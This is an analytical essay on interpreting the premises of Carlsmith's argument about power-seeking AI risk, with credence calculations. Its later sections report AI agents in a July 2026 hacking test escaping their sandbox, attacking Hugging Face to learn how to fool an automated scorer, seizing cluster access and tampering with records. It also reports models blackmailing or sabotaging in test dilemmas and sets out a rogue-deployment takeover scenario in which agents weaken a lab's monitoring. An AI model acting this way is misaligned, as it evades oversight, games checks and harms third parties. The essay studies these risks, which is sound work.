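By late 2026, agentic planning is the easiest condition to settle. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI forecaster made by the company FutureSearch. A program guides the AI through a long research process, giving it tools, prompts and advice about when to create subagents (further copies that take on part of the work). This counts as planning by Carlsmith's standard, since he doesn't require a system to have lasting objectives or act outside its task. The forecaster is also a small example of Garfinkel's modular systems.

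It is less clear whether today's leading language models have strategic awareness. They can explain in detail what an AI could do with more computing power, or what might happen if it resisted being turned off, so they have the knowledge Carlsmith describes. But whether they use that knowledge when they plan may vary with the model and the task, and a reader who thinks strategic awareness requires using it routinely could reasonably withhold judgement.

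Whether AI systems meet the advanced capabilities condition depends almost entirely on how we read it. They already outperform the best humans at some tasks in mathematics, programming and hacking. If a few such tasks are enough, the condition is met and the probability of Timelines is close to 100%.

Forecasting shows how much a stricter reading can change. It is plausibly a task that brings power, because good strategy in business, war or politics depends on it. The Astral Codex Ten post argues that AI now matches or beats the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* disputes this for the hardest subjects, such as geopolitics and emerging technology, on the grounds that nobody has run a proper head-to-head contest on them. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it earns money from human forecasters, though it is also building AI tools.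 But its request for a contest in which both sides get the same questions, information and scoring rules is reasonable.

Even a clear win for AI in that contest wouldn't show that it had fully automated forecasting. Good Judgment points out that in messy subjects, working out the question is often much of the work. To test FutureSearch's system on a project to end respiratory infections, the blogger first had to turn a vague interest into a precise question about whether the rate of colds would be cut in half by 2040. AI may already do all of forecasting if the task is only to put a probability on a finished question, but people still do an important part if it includes deciding what is worth asking and what to do about the answer.

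The same distinction applies to scientific research and engineering. On a stricter reading, which requires AI to take over a whole activity, today's systems don't clearly qualify, because people still choose many of the problems and direct much of the work. They fall short of Carlsmith's own preferred threshold, which is roughly the ability to do any task at lower cost than a human. However, Timelines requires only that APS systems be possible and financially feasible to build. A company might already be able to combine existing models into a system that automates a whole activity. If so, the premise would be true before anyone had built such a system.

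Someone who accepts the loosest reading might now set Timelines to 100%. If Carlsmith's other credences were about stronger systems, at least one of them should then change too. Suppose that only stronger systems could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage, and that progress so far has raised the chance of getting them by 2070 from 65% to 90%. If Incentives and Alignment Difficulty stay the same, High-Impact Failures should fall from 65% to about 59% (90% of 65%), and the total should be 7.1%. The increase from Carlsmith's 5.1% to 7.1% reflects AI progress. Keeping all his other credences unchanged would give 7.9%, and the extra 0.8 points would come from treating the arrival of weaker systems as proof that the stronger ones will follow.

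When a low bar settles Timelines, the uncertainty about how far AI will advance moves into a later premise. In this example that premise is High-Impact Failures, and anyone estimating it would have to remember to include that uncertainty. An early arrival could also affect the later premises in other ways. For example, Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

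Separate forecasts for several levels of capability can keep the uncertainty visible. *Thomas Larsen's shortform* suggests milestones such as automating coding, then all AI research, then roughly the whole economy. A forecaster could be nearly certain of the first and still doubtful about the last, and could then say which milestone the later premises refer to.

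## Where does the difficulty of alignment end and the decision to deploy begin?

The third premise, Alignment Difficulty, depends on engineering, but also on how well people control a system after release, whether the system deceives them, and how much people want to use it. These facts also affect the Incentives and High-Impact Failures premises, so it is hard to tell where Alignment Difficulty ends.

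Carlsmith discusses alignment and deployment in separate chapters, but none of his six premises is simply that someone will deploy a misaligned system. The third is about whether misaligned systems would be attractive to deploy, and the fourth begins with systems that people have already deployed. The probability that people decide to deploy therefore has to be included in the credence for the fourth premise. Reviewers could easily have included it in the third, because the form that Garfinkel and the others filled in puts the question about Alignment Difficulty at the end of the deployment section, just after a summary of why people might release dangerous systems.

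### The premise, clause by clause

The premise compares two kinds of APS system. Some "would be practically PS-aligned if deployed" (PS is short for power-seeking). Others would be practically PS-misaligned, "even if relevant decision-makers don't know this", but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". The premise is true if the aligned systems are much harder to develop than the misaligned ones.

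"Much harder" compares the difficulty of building aligned systems with that of building misaligned ones that people would want to deploy. If aligned systems take ten years to develop and misaligned ones that look safe take only one, the premise is true. But if tests expose most misaligned systems, developers might need nine years to build a misaligned system that anyone would want to deploy. The premise could then be false, even though alignment is no easier. In Carlsmith's example, a company that can't stop its house-cleaning robots from killing people's cats will struggle to make money from them.

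A system is practically PS-aligned if it never engages in misaligned power-seeking on the inputs it actually receives. Carlsmith divides this into two tasks. Developers have to give the system objectives that don't lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, and people then have to keep it from receiving inputs outside that set. People can also limit what the system can do. An AI scientist that is good at curing cancer but bad at hacking has fewer ways to gain power, and fewer still if it runs on a computer without internet access.

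Employers rely on similar controls. In Carlsmith's example, a contractor called Bob wants money for himself, but his employer doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and he would risk legal trouble if he stole. An AI system with bad objectives can likewise be practically PS-aligned, as long as the controls on it hold. So two readers could agree about what a system would do if it had the chance, and still give different credences because one trusts computer security more.

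The words "if deployed" also leave open who deploys the system and how. A model might be safe in a hospital that restricts and monitors it but dangerous in a firm that gives it unrestricted internet access. To estimate how hard it is to build an aligned system, a reader has to imagine a typical deployer, which already means judging how careful people will be.

The clause about what decision-makers know makes deception relevant. A system with long-term objectives might behave well in tests because deployment would give it more influence. Carlsmith thinks this could happen but doesn't know how common it would be. For this to happen, the system's objectives have to extend beyond its release, it has to gain enough from being deployed, and it has to fool people who are looking for this behaviour. When developers aren't fooled but deploy the system anyway, Carlsmith still counts its power-seeking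 as "unintended", though he admits this isn't very principled.

Whether a system is "superficially attractive to deploy" depends on buyers, competitors and the law. The third premise therefore overlaps with Incentives, which is why Carlsmith's credence drops to 35% when he no longer assumes strong incentives. It also overlaps with the fourth premise, High-Impact Failures. His reasons for doubting the third premise include regulation, legal liability, developers' fear of being harmed themselves, and limits on what the systems can do. Regulation, self-interest and those same limits are also among his reasons for doubting the fourth.

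The same fact can sometimes count toward two premises. Regulation might fail to make misaligned systems unattractive but still keep the damage below a trillion dollars. However, anyone estimating the fourth premise has to assume the third is true, which means regulation, liability and fear have already failed to make those systems unattractive. These safeguards should therefore count for less the second time. Carlsmith seems to allow for this, since he says the probability of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" once he assumes the second and third premises. Giving the safeguards full weight in both premises makes the estimate of total risk too low.

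### Full and practical alignment

Carlsmith also defines a stricter standard, full PS-alignment, which requires that a system not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input. This includes absurdly unlikely inputs, such as news that an asteroid and a nuclear bomb have hit the same bridge in the same millisecond. The standard covers only information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, much as we don't expect a soldier's loyalty to survive brain surgery. A system could meet it without sharing its designers' values, for example by shutting itself down when it encounters something unfamiliar.

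Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, especially if developers keep searching for systems that do well on tests without understanding or directly controlling their objectives. He gives the example of a system trained on mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit. It may learn to find green arrows instead of exits, and nobody will notice until it is given a maze with the arrow somewhere else. A flaw like this rules out full alignment in general, but it affects practical alignment only if the system is actually given such a maze.

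Carlsmith finds practical alignment much harder to judge, because it depends on how a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances interact. Developers might achieve it by building specialised systems, giving them short-term objectives, or using other AI to monitor them. But he also expects strong pressure to build more capable systems, and controls that work on weak systems may fail on stronger ones.

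Replacing the practical standard with the full one would make the premise easier to satisfy. Full alignment is at least as hard to achieve as practical alignment, because any fully aligned system is also practically aligned. Attractive systems that fall short of the standard would be at least as easy to build, because any practically misaligned system also falls short of full alignment. The gap in difficulty therefore cannot shrink, so the premise stays true in every future where it was true before.

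Carlsmith doesn't give a credence for the full version. If it were 90%, 468 of the 520 futures that reach the third premise would pass it, instead of 208. If the 260 added futures contain no high-impact failures, the credence in High-Impact Failures has to fall from 65% to 29%, and the total stays at 5.1%. A reader who changed the standard but left the 65% alone would get a total of 11.6%.

If 5% of the added futures contained high-impact failures, perhaps because one careless company ignored the precautions, the total risk would rise to about 5.6% with Carlsmith's usual probabilities for the later premises.

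Carlsmith's 40% chance that practical alignment is much harder could be the product of the 90% chance that full alignment is much harder and a 44% chance that, if so, practical alignment is too. Almost all of his doubt would then be about whether people can make up for imperfect objectives with limits, monitoring and incentives. Someone who reads only the arguments about why objectives go wrong could easily use 90% as their estimate for practical alignment.

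### How small a lapse counts?

Read literally, the practical standard is also very strict, because a single act of misaligned power-seeking on one real input violates it. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include seizing factories and weakening human institutions, but also misleading people about one's goals and gaining unauthorised information. He accepts that some misaligned power-seeking isn't particularly harmful, but says he won't try to narrow the definition further.

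On this reading, almost any widely used system would probably fail sooner or later. A few small lapses wouldn't put off many buyers, so misaligned systems that are attractive to deploy would be easy to build. The premise becomes very likely to be true, and nearly all the uncertainty about danger moves to the "high-impact" requirement in the fourth premise.

Recent events would matter a lot on the literal reading. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Some of these acts could be enough to make a system practically PS-misaligned, if they came from problems with its objectives and happened after deployment. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI systems would cause a trillion dollars' worth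 of damage.

Garfinkel put 15% for Alignment Difficulty on his form, and wrote that he was unsure what counted as PS-misaligned, since some cases might be mild or even benign. He supposed he was assuming "some minimum level of seriousness".

The table shows what would happen if he and Carlsmith both adopted the literal reading and gave the third premise 95%. It assumes that the futures this adds contain no high-impact failures.

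| | Carlsmith | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Difficulty, as given | 40% | 15% |
| High-Impact Failures, as given | 65% | 50% |
| Product of the two | 26% | 7.5% |
| High-Impact Failures if Alignment Difficulty is 95% | 27% | 8% |
| Original total for all six premises | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Total if High-Impact Failures stays as given | 12.2% | 2.6% |

If Garfinkel changed how he interpreted the third premise but forgot to update his answer to the fourth, his overall risk estimate would be more than six times as high.

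Garfinkel's minimum level of seriousness might explain part of the gap between his 15% and Carlsmith's 40%. If it explained the whole gap, his credence in High-Impact Failures should be higher than Carlsmith's, because he would have left out the mild cases that are least likely to end in disaster, but it is lower. Multiplying each man's two credences gives 26% for Carlsmith and 7.5% for Garfinkel. These products don't depend on where each of them drew the line, as long as he used the same one in both answers, so Carlsmith and Garfinkel probably do disagree about the danger. Garfinkel himself called the third premise the most important point of disagreement.

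A more precise version of the premise would need a threshold between a white lie and a trillion dollars of damage. If the threshold were set at the upper end, the third premise would include most of the fourth. Two examples in Carlsmith's footnotes suggest something in the middle. One, from Garfinkel, is a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise follows instructions. The other is a system that is great at hacking but tries to gain power through journalism, and writes badly. Neither is very threatening, so the threshold could be that a system resists correction, or uses its strongest abilities to gain power.

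Garfinkel also objected to how Carlsmith argues for the premise. Carlsmith argues from problematic objectives to power-seeking, so a reader has to estimate both how likely a system is to be misaligned in some way and how likely a misaligned system is to seek power. Garfinkel would rather estimate the chance of misaligned power-seeking directly.

Garfinkel imagines a system that is misaligned but doesn't seek power. Its developers want it to avoid violence and stay out of fire exits. They repeatedly penalise anything close to violence, but their training environment has only one fire exit, so the system learns to avoid only that door. In a new building it sometimes walks through fire exits, but it still never hurts anyone. Garfinkel doesn't see why such cases should be unusual.

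Carlsmith replied that the direct approach might well be better, and that the traditional argument may be "unnecessarily circuitous" if developers can focus specifically on removing power-seeking. The premise already refers to power-seeking, so asking about it directly wouldn't move the premise's boundary. But it would stop people from basing their credence on an easier question, such as whether AI systems will ever be perfectly aligned.

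The direct approach still needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable power-seeking. Carlsmith points out that developers want their systems to do some things that increase the systems' power, such as learning useful information, so they can't penalise all power-seeking. And a system that has learned not to murder people might instead do something nearly as bad, like freezing them. Garfinkel asks how natural this kind of failure is. He thinks it is an open question whether a useful AI system is more like a plane, which will crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, or a pair of trousers, which won't explode if made in any sensible way.

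### One training result, several credences

Experiments on alignment training can raise or lower the probability a reader assigns to the third premise, depending on how the reader interprets it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI had behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%.

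However, direct training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI never has to resist temptation itself. Training on this dataset matched the best result on the original test with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and it also improved behaviour in an audit.

These results support a high credence in Alignment Difficulty on the full standard, because even the well-trained model sometimes failed on inputs that researchers could easily write, and good behaviour in one setting didn't guarantee it in another. They also support a high credence on the literal practical standard. With a 1% failure rate and independent cases, the chance of at least one failure in 300 such dilemmas is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Users rarely create dilemmas like these, but a popular system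 would encounter many more than 300 tempting situations.

Someone who counts only serious lapses could read the same paper and lower their credence that alignment is difficult. A small, cheap dataset removed most of the bad behaviour and also helped in situations unlike the training examples. If this continues to work on stronger systems, aligned systems may not be much harder to build than misaligned ones.

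The results are also relevant to whether misaligned systems look attractive to deploy. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can hide misalignment without removing much of it. Developers who train this way will find it easier to produce a misaligned system that passes its tests. That would widen the gap in difficulty described in the third premise, even if alignment itself were no harder.

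*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), is better news about how much effort alignment takes. AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But because people already knew how to measure these failures, the results are less informative about deception that nobody has detected. Anthropic cautioned that such tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody had checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

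The time period matters too. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. These views are compatible because alignment could be manageable for today's models and much harder for the strongest systems built by 2070.

### Does alignment have to be much harder?

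Soares gave the third premise 90% in the six-premise version and 95% in the shorter one, yet he doesn't expect alignment to be of "herculean difficulty". He thinks it only has to be hard enough that people can't manage it between when one team has a sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one. Moderate difficulty is enough to kill everyone if that window is short and people are incompetent.

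He also doubts that a misaligned system has to look very good before people deploy it. In one of his scenarios, developers catch an AI drawing up plans to kill all humans, retrain it until the plans no longer appear, and carry on. In another, a government already has a copy of the code and is using it recklessly, so the developers decide that releasing it themselves is safer. People under this much pressure may persuade themselves that a system is fine, or deploy it knowing that it isn't.

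In his replies, Carlsmith finds the scenario with the government easy to imagine, but he thinks explicit plans to kill everyone would cause a much bigger reaction. He also expects years of work with systems capable enough to teach researchers about the real problem, and long delays before anyone gives new systems great power. The military, for instance, wouldn't hand its nuclear weapons to the first advanced AI it acquired. He attributes much of this delay to bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology, so some kinds of incompetence could make people safer. He worries that picturing deployment as one big red button is misleading, because developers can release systems in limited settings, learn what goes wrong and withdraw them.

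The experience of Kutasov and colleagues fits Carlsmith's picture fairly well. Anthropic found bad behaviour in one generation of Claude and improved the training of later ones. But the incidents that Lindsey describes still happened, so gradual learning hasn't prevented every serious failure in the real world.

If Soares is right about the window, catastrophe doesn't require alignment to be "much harder", and a strict reading of that phrase could leave out much of the risk. Suppose that alignment is much harder in half of the futures that reach the third premise and moderately harder in the rest, and that high-impact failures follow in 90% of the much harder cases and 80% of the moderately harder ones. The third and fourth credences then multiply to 45%, which leaves out the 40% of those futures where alignment is only moderately harder but high-impact failures still occur. On Carlsmith's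 more hopeful view, people usually solve a moderate problem in time, so the strict reading leaves out much less.

Soares probably wasn't using the strict reading. He wrote about what would make the premise "true-enough-to-kill-us", which suggests that his 95% includes futures where alignment is only moderately hard but people fail at it. Quoting that figure as his confidence that alignment is much harder would be a mistake.

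The third premise could include these cases by stating an event instead of a comparison: by 2070, someone deploys APS systems that are practically PS-misaligned. The third credence would then cover both the technical difficulty and the decision to deploy, and the fourth would cover only the harm that follows. Forecasters would no longer have to compare the difficulty of systems that nobody builds, but they would still need to agree on how serious a lapse has to be to count and when a system is considered deployed.

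## Does use inside the lab, or behaviour in training, count as deployment?

Carlsmith defines deployment as the point at which an AI system moves out of development and testing and into a position of real-world influence. The system can have this influence through people, such as staff who carry out its instructions. He compares deployment to a product launch, or to when people really start using the product, but he admits that there isn't always a single point, because developers may give a system more influence through many small decisions. His example is the language model GPT-3, which OpenAI first gave to a few people and then offered through a service it still controlled. The point of deployment is even harder to identify if a system keeps learning while in use.

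For simplicity, Carlsmith treats deployment as a single point and sorts failures by whether they begin before or after it. Some systems first seek power in training or testing, and others only after deployment, when they meet new inputs and opportunities. He prefers the early failures, because developers usually have better control at that stage and some tests try to provoke bad behaviour. But developers may not notice an early failure, and a system that deceives its trainers will probably go on deceiving people after release. A system might also break out of its training environment and gain real power although nobody chose to deploy it, which he calls "unintentional deployment".

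### Three readings of "deployed"

We can distinguish three readings of "deployment". On the release reading, a developer deploys a system by making it available to customers or the public. On the use reading, deployment begins when anyone relies on the system for real work, including the developer's own research. On the contact reading, a system is deployed whenever it can affect the outside world, even during training or a test.

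The use reading fits Carlsmith's discussion best. He imagines governments among those deciding whether to deploy a system, and national power among their motives. A military that built a system for itself and never sold it would be deploying it in his sense, but not on the release reading. His definition also requires a system to leave the laboratory, which is awkward because a model that writes a lab's code has plenty of influence while staying inside the lab.

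A wider reading of "deployment" makes the third premise, Alignment Difficulty, easier to satisfy. Practically PS-aligned systems become harder to build because more of the inputs they receive count. On the use reading, those inputs include the lab's own code, passwords and computing clusters. On the contact reading, they also include tests that researchers design to provoke failures. Misaligned systems that are attractive to deploy also become easier to build, since a lab might use a model for research that it would never sell to a hospital, and almost any model is attractive enough to test.

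The fourth premise, High-Impact Failures, covers more events if "deployment" includes use inside the lab or behaviour in training. Its credence can still fall, because it is conditional on the third premise, which is true in more futures under this wider definition.

The table gives an invented example, starting from the 520 futures that reach the third premise. We treat Carlsmith's credences as answers under the use reading. We assume that in 40 of his 135 futures with high-impact failures, the systems responsible never leave the organisation that built them, and that 15 of those 40 end in existential catastrophe. We also assume that breakouts from training or testing cause high-impact failures in ten more futures, five of which end in catastrophe.

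| Premise | Release reading | Use reading | Contact reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Difficulty | 35%, 182 left | 40%, 208 left | 60%, 312 left |
| High-Impact Failures | 52%, 95 left | 65%, 135 left | 46%, 145 left |
| Disempowerment | 40%, 38 left | 40%, 54 left | 41%, 59 left |
| Catastrophe | 95%, 36 left | 95%, 51 left | 95%, 56 left |

The totals are 3.6%, 5.1% and 5.6%. They differ only because each column counts different catastrophes; the person's beliefs about the future are the same in all three. The release reading leaves out the 15 catastrophes in which the systems never leave their developer, and the contact reading adds the five that begin with a breakout.

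Someone who estimates the third premise on the contact reading and the fourth on the use reading would use 60% and 65% for them and get a total of 7.7%, which is higher than the total on any single reading.

Carlsmith's term "unintentional deployment" makes it unclear whether breakouts belong in his total. If a breakout is a kind of deployment, the fourth premise can include it, but the third premise must also be true. That premise says that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are attractive to deploy. If it is true, a breakout could count even if nobody wanted to use the system that broke out. If developers can easily spot and reject misaligned systems, the third premise may be false, and a breakout would then fall outside the argument.

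In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares said that catastrophes of this last kind made up most of the risk he saw beyond the premises, but he didn't give a number for them.

### Why internal use matters now

The choice between the release and use readings matters more now that AI companies rely on their own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions that the company was monitoring most of its internal use of coding agents before July 2026. A model that writes code for a lab can affect the lab's security, its experiments and the training of later models before any customer uses it. Even a model the lab never releases could generate training data for one it does release.

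In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how AI agents could take over by first gaining control of the AI company itself. In this scenario, the agents set up a "rogue deployment", meaning that they keep running covertly inside the company. They weaken its monitoring, recruit newer, more capable models, and gain control as the company hands over more of its work. By then, governments and armed forces may also depend on the company's systems, which would let the agents seize hard power.

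If deployment means use, this catastrophe counts as long as the company was relying on the models for real work. If deployment means release, it counts only if released models take part in the later stages, which might happen if governments are customers by then. If the agents used only unreleased models to seize power, the chain would leave out the whole catastrophe under this second definition.

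Cotra wrote in August 2026 that leading agents would probably be capable of setting up a rogue deployment within six months. The forecast covers only this capability, and Cotra gives no probability that the later steps would follow. It also relies heavily on how much worse agents' misbehaviour had become in about half a year, a short period for projecting a trend.

### How the law draws the line

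California's law on the most advanced AI models defines "deploy" in roughly the same way as the release reading. Under *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Making it available mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count.

OpenAI has reported that its models and another lab's went beyond the scope of a test that the UK's AI Security Institute began in July 2026. The companies had shared the models with an outside body, but California's definition makes an exception for evaluators, so sharing them for the test didn't count as deployment.

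SB 53 treats internal use separately from deployment. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they review risks before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, but they must publish a report on a particular model only when they deploy it. A forecaster who used the law's definition of "deploy" would therefore exclude some of the catastrophes that the law requires companies to assess.

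The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses two other terms, "placing on the market" and "putting into service". Companies place a system or model on the EU market when they first make it available there. They put a system into service when they supply it for first use, or start using it themselves for its intended purpose. A company can therefore put its own system into service without selling it to anyone.

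The rules are less clear for the general-purpose models underneath such systems. *Recital 97*, an explanatory passage in the European Union's Act, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and if the use doesn't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that this exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced ones. But the recital also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before it places them on the market.

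A lab that uses an unreleased model to do AI research could argue that this last exclusion applies. A regulator could reply that the lab is now relying on the model to do a job, not just developing it. In a legal memorandum, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception and loss of control in AI systems, places experimentation, pre-training and post-training outside the Act, as long as they come before any internal or external deployment. It finds at least four possible readings that would bring internal deployment within the Act, but says some doubt remains about general-purpose models, because the relevant article mentions placing them on the market but not putting them into service.

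The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it recognise evaluations as integral to a model's entire lifecycle, which would include the period before release. But the European Commission describes the code as voluntary and intended for models placed on the European market, so a company that never plans to sell a model in Europe may have no reason to apply the code to it.

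### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It intended the agents to work without contact with one another or open internet access. They got around both restrictions, and hundreds of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and had found another way to produce the right answers. The automated scorer checked only the answers, but the agents believed it would also check their methods, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to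 learn how to fool it.

According to OpenAI, the behaviour began in training in May. In one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly tried to cheat by probing the systems around them, and the training reinforced this. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. One of the company's teams had seen some of the earlier behaviour in late May, but the company didn't connect the activity to Hugging Face until July 20. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on June 27, and that the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

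About 95% of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI said it never intended for production. If deployment means release, this model was not deployed. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, though OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test. Sol is harder to classify because Carlsmith's division between failures before and after deployment works best if testing ends when deployment begins, and companies keep testing models after releasing them.

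OpenAI also changed how it described the research model. Its first statement, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, used the term "pre-release model". In August the company called the main model internal-only. The two labels suggest different answers to the question of whether OpenAI found the model attractive to deploy, at least to the public.

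It is unclear whether staff relied on the model for their own work. Wijk and colleagues asked whether the models were deployed internally or used only for testing. Their answer identifies the models, but OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI did say that it restricted research access to the model after the incident, which suggests that researchers had access before. But having access for experiments falls short of relying on a model to do a job.

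On the use reading, OpenAI had not deployed the model before the breakout if it had used it only in training and tests. The breakout closely matches Carlsmith's unintentional deployment, since agents that OpenAI meant to contain gained influence over other companies' computers. On the contact reading, the agents were deployed by late May, when one in training first reached the internet without permission.

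Mission Local reports that a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting under California's law. KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but the wording in AGORA's copy of the law is narrower. It excludes deception against the developer only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. The official could still have been right, because the law also requires such deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and its other kinds of reportable incident all require serious harm.

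The agents' behaviour was probably misaligned power-seeking on Carlsmith's definition. They gained passwords, computing resources and control of other people's systems, none of which OpenAI intended. According to OpenAI, some stopped working on their own tasks and began acquiring access and information that might help the group. Wijk and colleagues found that agents took part despite recognising that the attack was out of scope and unethical, so they hadn't simply misunderstood their instructions. Some other agents refused to join.

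Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek power for reasons like passing a test, so it is a weak objection that these agents were only trying very hard to pass one. A better objection is that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks and removed safeguards. These conditions made the behaviour more likely, but OpenAI also had evidence that training had reinforced similar cheating, which suggests a problem with the agents' objectives as well.

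The evidence about motives is limited, partly because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of the more than a thousand very long transcripts, and those agents made mistakes. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of that model had joined the attack. The investigators saw no specific signs that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. They also didn't examine whether the attacking agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

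The incident is most informative about the Alignment Difficulty premise. On the contact reading, it is direct evidence that OpenAI had built practically PS-misaligned systems. On the other two readings, a lot depends on how the same models would behave in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that adding the software and standing instructions that accompany ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation more than a hundredfold. This supports Carlsmith's view that people can make an imperfect system safer by controlling its circumstances, but the comparison comes from OpenAI itself and covers one kind of test.

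The incident also weakens Carlsmith's reason for preferring failures before deployment, which was that he expected developers to have better control of a system during testing. In July, OpenAI applied fewer safeguards to the evaluation than to its public products, and the monitors it already used on much of its internal coding work weren't running. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A reader who gave breakouts almost no probability because they assumed labs watch their tests more closely than their products has reason to raise that estimate.

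The incident doesn't satisfy the fourth premise, High-Impact Failures, on any reading, because the known damage was far less than a trillion dollars. It is still indirect evidence that more capable agents could do serious damage, and it suggests that some of that damage could begin during a test.

It also bears on Disempowerment, because Carlsmith hopes there that smaller accidents will prompt people to correct the problem. OpenAI restricted the model, delayed some training and required monitoring for more of its tests and training runs. These are the kinds of correction he had in mind, though they came after several missed warnings. The July agents tampered with some of their own records to fool an automated scorer, but they made little effort to hide from people. Cotra worries that the next group of agents may hide better.

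Carlsmith could include breakouts by removing the word "deployed" from the fourth premise, so that it covered high-impact power-seeking by "some APS systems". Damage would then count whether it began in a product, a research project or a test. The third premise would still refer to deployment, and the estimate would still leave out breakouts in futures where aligned systems are not much harder to build than misaligned ones that seem attractive to deploy. But forecasters would no longer have to decide whether a system had been deployed when it caused the damage.

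## How much harm is high-impact, and how much lost power is disempowerment?

The fourth premise, High-Impact Failures, is also true only if misaligned power-seeking causes a great deal of damage, and the fifth, Disempowerment, is true only if it goes much further. We can think of the two premises as points on one curve, which gives the probability that the harm exceeds any given size. If we raise the amount of harm that counts as high-impact, our credence in the fourth premise should fall, and our credence in the fifth, given the fourth, should rise.

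### The trillion-dollar bar

Carlsmith counts harm as high-impact if it causes more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, and compares this threshold with three past disasters. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, the Chernobyl nuclear accident about $770 billion, and Covid-19 about $16 trillion in the United States alone. The threshold is therefore a little over six times the cost of Katrina and a sixteenth of the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. It is also about 1% of world economic output in 2021.

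The premise adds up the damage from all the systems involved. One attack on power grids might cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, but so would 11,000 unrelated thefts of $100 million each, spread over several decades. The thefts would be much weaker evidence than the attack that AI systems could take control of the world.

Carlsmith also doesn't specify what counts as damage. The Covid figure comes from the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, who counted lost output and also put a dollar value on deaths and ill health. Including deaths in this way makes the threshold easier to reach than counting only property and production.

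A fixed sum also becomes easier to reach as the world gets richer. If AI made the world economy ten times larger by 2060, a trillion 2021 dollars would be about 0.1% of a year's output, and a fairly ordinary failure might cost that much. Carlsmith meant the figure only as an example, but it was reviewers' main guide to what "high-impact" means.

### Moving the bar

Given the first three premises, Carlsmith's credences in the next two multiply to 0.65 × 0.40 = 26%. This is the probability that misaligned AI disempowers humanity, and it doesn't depend on the damage threshold for "high-impact", as long as every disempowerment involves damage above that threshold. So if *h* is his credence that the damage exceeds a different threshold, his credence in Disempowerment should be 0.26 / *h*.

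Suppose he would give an 80% chance of damage greater than Katrina's and a 45% chance of damage greater than Covid's in the United States. These figures are invented, but the second has to be lower because it requires more damage.

| Bar | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Total | Total if Disempowerment stays at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160 billion | 80% | 32.5% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| $1 trillion | 65% | 40% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
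| $16 trillion | 45% | 58% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

Disempowerment must become more likely as the damage threshold rises, because a world in which AI has already done $16 trillion of damage is in much worse trouble than one in which it has done as much damage as Hurricane Katrina. A reader who changes the threshold but keeps the 40% probability of disempowerment gets a total of 6.3% or 3.6% without changing any belief about AI.

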